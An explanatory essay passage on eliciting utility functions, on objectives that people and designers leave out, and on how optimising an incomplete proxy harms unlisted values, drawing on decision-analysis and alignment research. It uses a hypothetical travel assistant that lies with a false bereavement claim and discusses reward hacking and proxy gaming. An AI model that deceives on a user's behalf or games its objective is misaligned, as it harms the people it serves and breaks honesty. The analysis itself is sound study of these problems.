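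Suppose car A has an expected utility of 0.60 and car B has 0.55, but B's utility is more uncertain. A question about B is equally likely to get a yes, which would raise B to 0.75, or a no, which would lower it to 0.35. The program would recommend B after a yes and A after a no, so the expected utility of its recommendation is (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675 if it asks. It is 0.60 if the program doesn't ask, so the question is worth 0.075. A question is worth nothing if the program would recommend the same car after either answer. The program looked only one question ahead, because planning a whole sequence takes much more computation.

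The car-rental problem had variables with between two and nine values each, which makes 61,917,364,224 conceivable configurations. The GAI model described them with 378 numbers and 13 groups of at most five variables each. The researchers simulated all the customers. For each of three kinds of prior distribution, they drew 30 utility functions at random and used each one to generate answers to 100 questions.

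Fifty of the program's questions cut the error in its recommendations by at least half, while 100 randomly chosen questions cut it by at most 20%. The initial error was about 13% with a uniform prior and slightly more than 2% with a bell-shaped one. The program took about a second to work out each question, which is fast enough for a conversation with a real customer.

These are good results for so large a problem, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated customers' utility functions came from the same distributions that the program started with and had exactly the groups that it assumed. The program was also given the anchors' utilities, so the experiment left out the questions about complete cars, which a real customer would probably find the hardest.

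### Bounds instead of probabilities

A designer may have no good basis for a prior. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier 2012, first presented in 2007) replaces the probabilities with upper and lower bounds. Each answer rules out some utility functions, and the program considers the worst case under those that remain. If U is the set of remaining functions, the regret of choosing x when x′ is available is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) over all u in U. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret against any available alternative. The program recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret, a criterion called minimax regret.

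Suppose the answers so far put car A's utility between 0.55 and 0.70, B's between 0.30 and 0.90, and C's between 0.40 and 0.60, with no other connection between them. By choosing A, the customer could lose up to 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 compared with the best alternative. This maximum regret is 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C, so the program recommends A. If it then asks whether B's utility is at least 0.60, a yes leads it to recommend B and reduces the maximum regret from 0.35 to 0.10, while a no keeps A as the recommendation and reduces it to 0.05.

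The 2007 program could ask about the bounds of a local value, the order of two local combinations, or the utilities of the anchors. It chose each question by comparing the current recommendation with the alternative that would cause the most regret, then asking about a number that contributed a lot to the gap between them.

The researchers tested six mixtures of question types on the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments with eight attributes, and averaged the results over 20 random draws of the user's utilities and the initial bounds. In the car-rental test, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions for every mixture except the one that used only local comparisons. Only the mixtures with questions about anchors reduced regret to zero. People find comparisons easier than questions about probabilities, and comparisons worked well for about the first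 ten questions.

Simulated users again gave all the answers. The researchers later tested the approach with real users. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) describes a study in which forty people used a program that helps students find rental accommodation. The study examined how well the elicitation worked and whether the users understood and accepted minimax regret.

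### What the designers supplied

The designers of both programs gave every variable a finite list of values and told the program which configurations were available, using ten hard constraints for the cars in the 2007 test and the database itself for the apartments. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) describe their intended setting as one where the decisions and their effects are fixed and only the users' utility functions vary. They note that a program does not directly need information about a user's preferences over outcomes that cannot happen.

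The software saves the customer a lot of time because it doesn't need to ask about cars the company doesn't have, such as a convertible with a roof rack. But an assistant that can telephone other companies may find such a car, and it may have learned very little from the earlier questions about what the car is worth to the customer. This problem is manageable because both attributes are in the model, so the assistant can see that the bounds on the car's value are still wide and ask another question.

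The designers also supplied the groups. Braziunas and Boutilier take them as given in 2007, and in 2005 they rank methods for discovering them among the most important remaining tasks. Engel and Wellman (2008), in *CUI Networks*, argue that GAI conditions are difficult to identify unless they follow from simpler conditions about pairs of attributes or sets of attributes. A customer can probably say whether the size of the boot matters more on a long trip, but would find it much harder to judge whether they are indifferent between all lotteries with the same marginal distributions on 13 overlapping groups. Engel and Wellman also warn that people whose preferences violate an assumed independence may be unable to give meaningful answers to questions that rely on it.

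Recent work requires less input from users. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (2026) learns a person's utility function from choices between pairs of options and tests the method on rental listings from two European cities. Its prior comes from a language model's interview with the user. The method compresses the listings' many features into a shorter set of numbers and learns preferences over those, which improved the accuracy of its final rankings by 12%. A person comparing two listings may react to something that no designer thought to name, but the model can learn from that reaction only to the extent that the recorded features reflect it.

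### Attributes outside the model

The conditioning sets justify leaving most of the model's attributes out of a local question. If the attributes are grouped correctly, the levels of the omitted ones don't affect the answer. But the question also leaves out everything the designers never put in the model, and no theorem guarantees that those things don't affect the answer.

Let x stand for all the listed attributes together, and z for whatever else the person cares about. When the program asks the customer to compare two cars, the customer has to assume something about z, presumably the ordinary state of affairs, in which the company owns the car, nobody lied to get it, and the rental harms no one. If z₀ stands for this ordinary state, the elicitation measures only u(x, z₀), however many questions the customer answers.

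What this reveals about other values of z depends on whether x is utility independent of z. If it is, the utility functions for x at z and at z₀ represent the same preferences, so one must be a stretched and shifted version of the other. Bacchus and Grove and Engel and Wellman both state the result, which in the present notation is

u(x, z) = a(z) + b(z) u(x, z₀), with b(z) > 0.

At z₀, a is 0 and b is 1. In Bacchus and Grove's example, which has only health and wealth as variables, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, healthy and poor 2, sick and wealthy 1, and sick and poor 0. Suppose an analyst lists only health and questions only wealthy people. The elicited utilities are then 5 for health and 1 for sickness. Multiplying these by b = 0.5 and adding a = −0.5 gives the utilities for poor people, 2 and 0. The elicited numbers are wrong for a poor person, but they still rank gambles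 on health correctly.

The formula extends the earlier argument for leaving Mexico's foreign relations off the list. If two actions lead to the same z, their expected utilities contain the same a(z) and the same positive b(z), so the action with the higher elicited score is also better. This also holds when z is uncertain, as long as z has the same probabilities under both actions and is independent of x.

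When the actions lead to different values of z, the ranking also depends on a(z), and no question has asked about it. In the earlier example of the travel assistant, the ticket bought with a false bereavement claim scored 0.80 and an honest ticket scored 0.50. Let z₁ be the state in which the assistant has lied. The traveller prefers the dishonest ticket only if

a(z₁) + 0.80 b(z₁) > 0.50.

If b(z₁) is 1, a(z₁) must be above −0.30. If b(z₁) is 0.9, because the traveller enjoys a good trip a little less after the lie, a(z₁) must be above −0.22. More questions about price, duration and stops would make the values 0.80 and 0.50 more precise but would not narrow the range of a(z₁).

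Somebody has to realise that the lie is worth asking about, but after that a and b are easy to find. Suppose the scale gives 1 to the best honest trip and 0 to the worst. The assistant could ask for the probability p at which the traveller finds the worst honest trip as good as a lottery that gives the best honest trip with probability p and the worst dishonest trip otherwise. If the answer is 0.3, then 0 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 a(z₁), which gives a(z₁) = −0.43. A standard gamble on the best dishonest trip measures a(z₁) + b(z₁). If it comes out at 0.57, b(z₁) is 1, and the dishonest ticket has a utility of 0.80 − 0.43 = 0.37, less than the honest one. The answers to these two questions are enough to correct the score of every dishonest ticket, without asking the traveller again about price, duration and stops.

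### When the ranking reverses

Utility independence is a substantial assumption to make about attributes nobody has listed. Bacchus and Grove consider people fairly good at judging what is relevant to what, and this may well be true of attributes people are looking at. But a designer cannot ask a customer whether preferences over cars are independent of something neither of them has in mind.

Engel and Wellman extend the health and wealth example with a choice between living in the city and in the country, and the independence fails in this case. For a rich person in top physical condition, the city has a utility of 12 and the country 10. For a poor person in the same condition, the city has 3 and the country 4. If wealth were omitted from the elicitation and a rich person answered the questions, the resulting recommendation would be the city for everyone, even though a poor person in top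 condition prefers the country. No positive b(z) can turn 12 and 10 into 3 and 4, because multiplying two numbers by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which is larger.

A ranking of gambles can also reverse when the order of the outcomes stays the same. For city dwellers in the same example, being fit, in good health or sick has a utility of 12, 8 or 5 for the rich and 3, 2 or 1 for the poor. Suppose a person can either stay in good health for certain or take a treatment that makes them fit with probability 0.45 and sick otherwise. The treatment has an expected utility of 8.15 for the rich person, which is more than 8, but 1.9 for the poor person, which is less than 2. An analyst who checked only the order of the three health levels would miss this reversal, because both groups order them the same way.

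A preference between rental cars can depend on something the 26 variables leave out. A customer who expects to drive only on motorways may prefer a large car, but may prefer a small one if a travel agent's software moves the holiday to a hill town with narrow streets.

### Why the uncertainty does not cover a missing attribute

Both of Braziunas and Boutilier's programs represent uncertainty only about the numbers in their models, which does not make them cautious about unfamiliar options. The 2005 program spreads its probabilities over different values for these numbers, but every resulting utility function depends on x alone. Each function therefore gives the same utility to two outcomes that have the same x and a different z. As a result, the program assigns probability 1 to a difference of zero between the two, no matter how widely it spreads its probabilities over the numbers.

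Minimax regret has the same limitation. It protects the customer against every utility function in U, but those functions depend only on x. If a dishonest ticket and an honest one have the same price, duration and stops, the regret of choosing the dishonest one is zero. The bound's fall from 0.30 to 0.05 in the car-rental test therefore limits the customer's possible loss if the 26 variables cover every difference between the cars. Otherwise, the bound could reach zero while the true loss remained large.

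Boutilier and colleagues describe a related case in which the attribute is on the list. If attribute D appears in none of the terms of a GAI function, the function implies that the user has no preference between D's values, a claim that a designer can test by asking the user. If an attribute is missing from the list, the program also treats the user as indifferent to it, but no one has claimed that the user is indifferent, and the program has no question that would test this.

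Designers could try adding an unknown term to the model for whatever is missing. With minimax regret, this works well if the program can identify the unusual options. Suppose the designers let a(z₁) range from −1 to 0 for the dishonest ticket, keep b at 1, and leave the honest ticket's utility at 0.50. The dishonest ticket's utility is then between −0.20 and 0.80. The maximum regret is 0.70 for the dishonest ticket and 0.30 for the honest one, so the program recommends the honest ticket. There would also be good reason for the program to ask the traveller about the lie.

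But in this calculation the designers had already marked the dishonest ticket as unusual. If they don't know which options to mark, they could give every option its own unknown term between −1 and 0. The honest ticket's utility could then be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.50. Choosing the dishonest ticket could still leave the traveller up to 0.70 worse off than choosing the honest one, but choosing the honest ticket could now leave them up to 1.30 worse off than choosing the dishonest one, so the program again recommends the dishonest ticket.

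## MBA students who left out half of their objectives

An analyst who suspects that an attribute is missing can ask the person what else matters, but this helps only if the person can say. An objective is something a person wants from a decision, such as a short journey. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that business students left out about half of the objectives they later called relevant.

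### From a blank page to a master list

In the first of three studies, MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school. Each student wrote down every objective relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. The next page showed a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and the student ticked the ones that mattered. The student then marked each ticked item that meant the same as an objective on the first page. One broad objective could match several items. Finally, the student ranked the ten most important objectives.

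The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 items. They had generated 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the master list. 71% of the students had missed at least one of their five most important objectives.

Students may have ranked their own ideas higher because they remembered writing them, so in the second study the researchers waited a week before asking for the rankings. The 70 executive MBA students with usable answers had generated an average of 6.6 objectives and recognised 7.7. Of these students, 35% had missed their most important objective, compared with 10% in the first study.

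Both groups had already chosen a school. The third study involved 28 students who were still choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still generated an average of 6.8 relevant objectives and recognised another 7.9 on a master list of 29. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had generated at 7.4 on average, and those they had only recognised at 6.8.

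People seem to think of the more important objectives first. In the second study, about half of the recognised objectives ranked in the top ten (3.8 of 7.7), while probably most of the self-generated ones did. But the small gap in the internship ratings suggests that the students were not just forgetting trivial objectives.

Students who left out half of their objectives did not necessarily lose half of their utility function. They rated importance without being given a range of outcomes for each objective, so someone could give pay an 8 even if every internship paid the same. Some objectives also overlap, so a student who forgot "enhances my resume" but remembered wanting to attract full-time job offers may have lost very little. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

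### Twelve executives at Seagate

Experienced managers also left a lot out when Keeney interviewed them in the 1990s. Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted a common set of objectives for them. Keeney spoke to 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about groups such as customers and shareholders, and sent each one a written list to correct.

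Together, the executives produced 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and covered about five of the categories. Keeney's prompts included society, but only one executive named a specific objective concerning it, which was to be a good corporate citizen.

The evidence from the executives is weaker than the evidence from the student studies. A combined list will almost always be longer than any one person's list, and the executives approved the combined list as a group instead of ticking items privately. Some executives may also have left out an objective because it was a colleague's responsibility.

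### Low effort, demand effects and generous matching

The students may have left out objectives because they rushed. Bond and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items. In the first study, the correlation between list length and the number of new items recognised was instead slightly positive, at 0.18, and not statistically significant. This is not a strong test, because students who list objectives freely may also tick more of them, which would hide the effect of haste. The internship study provides better evidence because it gave students a week to think, although nobody checked how much thinking they did.

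The students may also have ticked items to look thorough, which psychologists call a demand effect. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous, but they can't have been completely anonymous, since in two of the studies each student received an individual list by email. The internship ratings provide better evidence, because they included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees. Students gave it only 2.9, so they were not rating everything highly.

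It's harder to show that a recognised objective mattered to the student before the list appeared. Pew Research Center describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it in an open question. The list may have reminded some voters of their real reason and offered others an easy answer. The same ambiguity affects the MBA studies. Comparing the students' recognised objectives with the internships they later chose might have helped resolve it.

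Generous matching would make the students' lists look more complete than they were. One student matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to the chance to interact with senior managers, and the researchers accepted all such matches. But the researchers' totals also exclude objectives that students wrote down and could not match to anything on the master list, which averaged 1.8 per student in the first study. Including them raises the self-generated total from 6.0 to 7.8, against 7.6 recognised, so the students still missed about half.

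### Prompts that lengthen the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for the causes of these omissions and for remedies. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a list of 36 and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable explanations, about half said they had thought too narrowly, and just over a third said they had not thought deeply enough.

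In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship. Each student then received one of six prompts. The simplest was a request to review the list and add anything missing. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
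|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone made a large difference, and the students rated the added objectives about as important as the first ones (7.23 against 7.28). This suggests that effort played a larger part in the 2008 results than the researchers thought at the time. Students can find more objectives if they don't believe they have finished.

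Even the students with a target of nine ended up writing only about 11 objectives, while the 2008 internship students ticked nearly 15 on a master list. The comparison is rough because writing objectives is a different task from ticking them.

Prompting people with categories can lengthen their lists without recovering many of the objectives they missed. In a smaller experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic and added 4.5 more when they saw categories such as "personal objectives after graduating". Their first lists missed an average of 12.3 items that they later ticked on a master list, and the additions recovered only 2.9 of those. In another experiment, MBA students who worked with categories from the start averaged 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for an unaided group, but both groups then recognised another 7.9 on the master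 list. Giving students four sample objectives did not help either, perhaps because the samples kept their attention on similar ideas.

A master list seems to be the most effective aid, and not only for business students. In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) worked with 71 stakeholders in five decisions about Swiss wastewater infrastructure. Participants named an average of 3.3 objectives by brainstorming and 12 with a master list. Category prompts and an exercise in taking another person's perspective did not help substantially. Using the survey, the participants in each decision produced 30 to 38 distinct objectives, and five to nine people were enough to produce them all.

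### Master lists from language models

Someone still has to write the master list, and a language model can do so in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert compared lists from GPT-4o Mini with those that decision analysts had published for six organisational and policy decisions. They gave the model's lists a median completeness rating of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. For the evacuation of large buildings, the model left out risks to responders and effects on friends and relatives. Keeney reviewed the evacuation lists and thought they were better than most individuals could create, but not good enough for a formal analysis.

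The model did much better on a defense department's energy decisions, with scores of 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this was because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents, which the model had probably seen too. This is encouraging for decisions people have already written about, but less so for new ones.

GPT-4o Mini was a small model, and the best models of late 2026 would probably write better lists. But *CritLens* (2026), which presents a tool for finding decision criteria in reviews, still reports coverage below 60% for the initial criteria a language model produced in its case studies.

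Asking a model for help can also change the person's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 Americans, some of whom talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes about a decision between personal advancement and a commitment to someone close. The conversation temporarily shifted their reported priorities toward personal concerns, although the researchers had instructed the models to act only as thinking partners. An analyst who uses a chatbot to fill gaps in the list may therefore get different weights afterwards.

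### Forgotten and unforeseeable objectives

These experiments measure objectives that people forget but recognise once somebody else names them. An objective that nobody involved has thought of won't be on the master list for participants to tick, so the experiments can't measure it.

A master list can have gaps even for a familiar decision. Bond and colleagues wrote their first list by brainstorming and talking to former MBA students, but it left out school ranking, alumni support, and the diversity of students and faculty. They added these to the list for their second study because several students had written them in.

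A method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake from two catches gives a rough estimate of how many relevant objectives were on neither list. The students' own lists contained an average of 7.4 objectives, and 1.8 of these had no match on the master list, so the master list covered 5.6 of the 7.4, or 76%. If it covered the same share of everything relevant to a student, the 13.6 ticked items were 76% of the total, which was therefore 13.6 / 0.76, or about 18. The two lists together contained 13.6 + 1.8 = 15.4 relevant objectives, which would leave between two and three on neither.

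This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the researchers were as likely to think of an objective that a student forgot as one that the student remembered, but some objectives are harder for everyone to think of. An objective that neither the students nor the researchers could have thought of would not affect the estimate. The Swiss result has a similar limit. A tenth participant adding nothing shows that people with similar experience have run out of ideas, but the list may still be incomplete.

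The travel assistant's false bereavement claim shows how honesty can fall into this gap. Many travellers would tick "don't lie on my behalf" as soon as they saw it, but a master list compiled from people who have bought tickets would be more likely to include legroom and luggage. Somebody would probably add honesty only after thinking about what a software assistant can do, or after seeing one lie. So whether an objective is foreseeable depends on who writes the list and which actions they have in mind.

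A careful elicitor can probably recover most of the forgotten objectives for a familiar decision. On this evidence, the best method is to have several people write their own lists, tell them that the lists are incomplete, ask for a specific number of additions, and then show everyone the combined list. But we have little reason to expect this method to produce a complete list for an agent that invents its own options, because a new kind of action can affect things that no earlier choice affected. Records of what such agents have done would help, but only with actions similar to those recorded.

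Even when a person lists many objectives, analysts usually include only some of them in the utility function. Bond and colleagues (2010) give the example of a decision with 30 objectives, of which an analyst might use eight to screen out poor alternatives and five to compare the rest formally. This is sensible when the analyst knows the alternatives. If an agent later proposes a new one, the analyst should check it against all 30 objectives, since the person has already said that they all matter.

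## A recommender system told about two of four things that matter

The MBA students left out objectives that had not occurred to them. Designers of AI systems also leave out objectives they know about, because they cannot measure them well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out what happens when a capable agent optimises such an incomplete list in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers tell the system to maximise A and B.

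### The model

In the model, a human cares about L attributes, and a state of the world has a level for each. The human's utility function U is continuous and strictly increasing, so raising one attribute while the others stay the same makes the human better off. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if R(s) ≤ 0, where R is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can take.

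The human gives an AI agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The proxy is also continuous and strictly increasing. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score. The main results assume nothing else about the agent's route, so they apply to any optimisation method.

For the recommender, utility is A + B + C + D, and a state is feasible if

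A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

This limit represents the users' finite attention and the space on the page. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of resources, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

The proxy objective, A + B, is correct about A and B. If an elicitor had asked the designers about these two attributes, with C and D held at default levels, accurate answers would have produced the same function, apart from a constant.

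### The score rises while utility falls

Suppose every floor is 0 and the system starts with a random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. The levels are (2, 2, 6, 6). Their squares add up to 80, which leaves 20 units of resources spare. The system raises A and B together, and it cuts C and D together once the spare resources run out.

| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy score | Utility |
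|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four levels equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first improvements use spare resources, so nothing has to be given up for them. The next ones require tradeoffs but add more utility than they take away, bringing it to 20, the highest of any feasible state. After that, every rise in the score lowers utility, though slowly at first. A designer who checked when the score had gone from 10 to 12 would find that utility had fallen by only half a point. Raising the score by the last 1%, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by almost 2 points and leaves the designers worse off than before they switched the system on.

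Any other pair of attributes would give the same final utility, because all four play the same part in the formulas. Fully optimising one attribute gives a utility of 10, optimising three gives 17.3, and optimising all four gives 20. With three attributes on the list, the designers would still end up better off than at the start.

### Why unlisted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose the final state has diversity above its minimum. The agent can reduce diversity slightly without changing its score, which doesn't depend on diversity. This frees some resources, because the cost function rises with every attribute. Since the function is continuous, the freed resources allow at least a small increase in revenue. The resulting state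 is feasible and has a higher score, so the supposed final state wasn't the best one for the agent.

At (7, 7, 1, 1), for example, cutting diversity to 0.9 frees 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 units. Revenue can then rise to √49.19, or about 7.014. This change raises the score by 0.014 but lowers utility by 0.086.

The proof relies on the attributes competing for resources. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, remarked that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. If the same conversations produced both good engagement and a healthy community, so that D always equalled B, maximising A + B would give about (8.2, 4.1, 0, 4.1). Diversity would still fall to zero, but utility would be 16.3 instead of 14.1. Similarly, the travel assistant would have no reason to lie if lies had no effect on fares.

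### When the loss has no limit

The recommender's losses are fairly small because no attribute can fall below 0. Lower floors can make them much larger. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a case with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, and resources allow any state with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If an agent maximises only happiness, beauty falls to its floor. With a floor of 0, happiness and utility are both 4.25, while the highest possible utility is 6.64. With a floor of −5, happiness is 4.32 and utility is −0.68. With a floor of −100, happiness is still 4.32, but utility is −95.7.

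Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses like these. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

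If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy objective, any unlisted attribute and any utility level u, optimisation drives utility to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if this result holds for every incomplete proxy objective, the sets must be compact.

The main step of the proof is the same trade as before. A compact set contains a state with the set's highest proxy score. If the floor of an unlisted attribute is low enough, the agent can lower that attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that maximum. So the highest-scoring states lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

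Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer an easier way to test whether the sets are compact. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommender, an attribute at level a has a sensitivity of 1/(2a), which is 0.25 at level 2 and 0.1 at level 5. The sets are compact if utility and resource use are both sums of one-attribute terms, each attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as its level rises, and the resources needed for an extra unit never drop below some positive amount. The additive functions that decision analysts often use therefore offer no protection.

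### When an omission does no harm

The condition fails if utility and cost are both plain sums of the attributes. Suppose utility is x + y and a state is feasible if x + y ≤ 10. The feasible states with a utility of at least 5 form an unbounded strip between two parallel lines, so the set isn't compact. An agent that maximises x gives up one unit of y for each extra unit of x. With a floor of −100 for y, it ends at x = 110 and y = −100. Utility is still 10, the highest possible, because the human gains on one attribute exactly what they lose on the other.

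An analyst could leave Mexico's foreign relations off the list because no strategy would change them. Here the agent changes the unlisted attribute enormously, and leaving it out is harmless only because of the rate of exchange.

When compactness fails, however, only some omissions are safe. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 5. An agent that maximises y also maximises utility, wherever the floors are. But an agent that maximises x gives up a unit of y, worth 2, for every unit of x, worth 1, so utility falls without bound as the floor for y gets lower.

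Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm, for two reasons. First, it doesn't depend on where the floors are. The happiness-and-beauty case satisfies it, but if beauty has a floor of 0 and both attributes start at 2, maximising happiness raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness fails for every utility function with a lower limit, even though people with such a function can lose a great deal. If no state can be worse than 0, every state within the resource limit has a utility of at least 0, and these states extend to infinity if we ignore the floors.

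Neth prefers a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unlisted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse for the human than the starting state. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that an agent that settles on a final state leaves the human worse off. Designers can at least discuss whether it holds, for instance by asking whether any amount of revenue would make up for a website with no community well-being.

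The condition is stricter than it needs to be. It would be enough to require that the initial state has a higher utility than every feasible state in which all the unlisted attributes are at their floors. The recommender fails the stricter condition because a state with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a utility of 17.3, more than the initial 16. But the system drives diversity and well-being to zero together, and feasible states with both at zero have a utility of at most 14.14, so it meets the weaker condition.

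Neth also compares the loss with the utility given up to find the full utility function. The recommender ends 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 below the best state. If the alternative is to optimise A + B fully, finding and using the complete function is worthwhile as long as doing so uses up no more than 5.86 units of utility.

### All four attributes with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes helps a lot even if the designers set their weights too low. A recommender that maximises A + B + C/2 + D/2 ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0. But very poor weights can be worse than leaving attributes out. With 97% of the weight on revenue and 1% on each of the others, utility is only 10.3.

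In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about objectives that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, such an objective can drive utility down to a given level exactly when some state on the frontier has a utility that low. For the recommender, the lowest utility on the frontier is 10, when revenue is 10 and everything else is 0. Cross and colleagues show only that these objectives exist and leave open how likely designers or a training process are to arrive at one.

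*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its principal wants. The agent divides a limited budget of effort between several kinds of quality, and it puts too little effort, though not necessarily none, into those outside the evaluation. Suppose the two influences are equally strong, the evaluation weights A and B correctly, and quality is the square root of effort. The limit on effort is then the same as the recommender's limit on squares, and the agent acts as if C and D had half their proper weight. Utility is again 19.0. The first theorem's bleak prediction therefore applies to an agent that responds only to the proxy objective.

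Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations fall behind as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool adds one thing to check, and one pair in five adds another, 10 tools require 19 checks and 100 tools require 1,090. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 53% of the required checks for 10 tools, but only 9% for 100. This assumes that every interaction needs its own measurement. A broad question, such as whether the customer got what they asked for, might cover many interactions at once, though less precisely.

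Other small errors can do more harm than a low weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. The agent earns a reward of M for reaching a final goal, then must wait a very long time before it can earn more. If the proxy objective also gives M/20 for each moment spent at a useful step on the way, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying at that step forever.

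According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when a proxy's errors are random, the effect of optimising it depends on how common extreme errors are. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

### Holding the unlisted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first requires the agent to keep every unlisted attribute at its starting level, so its instructions have to refer to the full state of the world even though its score depends only on the listed attributes. The proxy objective is the true utility function with the unlisted attributes set to those starting levels, so the proxy score equals utility in every state the agent is allowed to visit, and the agent can't raise one without raising the other. The recommender would stop in the second row of the table,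 at 19.48.

This is ideal for an elicited utility function, because the elicitor's questions measure u(x, z₀), where z₀ is the ordinary state of everything off the list, and the remedy keeps those things at z₀. It is hard, though, to keep an agent from affecting things that nobody has named. Some researchers have tried to limit an agent's impact on the world as a whole, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that their measures work only in relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds. The measures require observing the state of the environment, which is impossible in a large, open-ended one.

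Even a perfect version could go wrong, because the world changes on its own. A NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not on the list. An agent required to hold that height constant would have to keep cutting the tree.

### Changing the proxy along the way

In the second remedy, the human watches the agent and, at regular intervals, gives it a new proxy objective or switches it off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the agent could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. In the worst case, the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces unlisted attributes only as far as its gains in score require.

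With an efficient agent, the human should list the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. If utility is smooth and concave and cost is smooth and convex, any rise in the score based on that list also raises utility, as long as the agent stays close enough to the current state. At the recommender's starting point, A and B have a sensitivity of 0.25 and C and D have 0.083, so the designers are right to list A and B. At (7, 7, 1, 1), A and B have 0.07 and C and D have 0.5, so the designers should list C and D. The agent has to work slowly enough for them to change the list, and it must not prevent them from doing so.

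Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the human lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the recommender could first set revenue and diversity to 5.48 each, raising utility to 18.95. It could then set engagement quality and well-being to 4.47 each, raising utility to 19.90. Two more trades, one between revenue and engagement quality and one between diversity and well-being, bring all four to 5.

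The agent never has more than two attributes in its objective, but the designers need to know the sensitivities of all four. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that calculating them requires the true utility and cost functions, and anyone who had the true utility function could give it to the agent. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. The designers left community well-being off the list because it was hard to measure, and for the same reason they may not notice when it has become urgent. Still, the remedy doesn't require writing down the whole utility function. A rough idea of what matters most at present may be enough, and people often have that.

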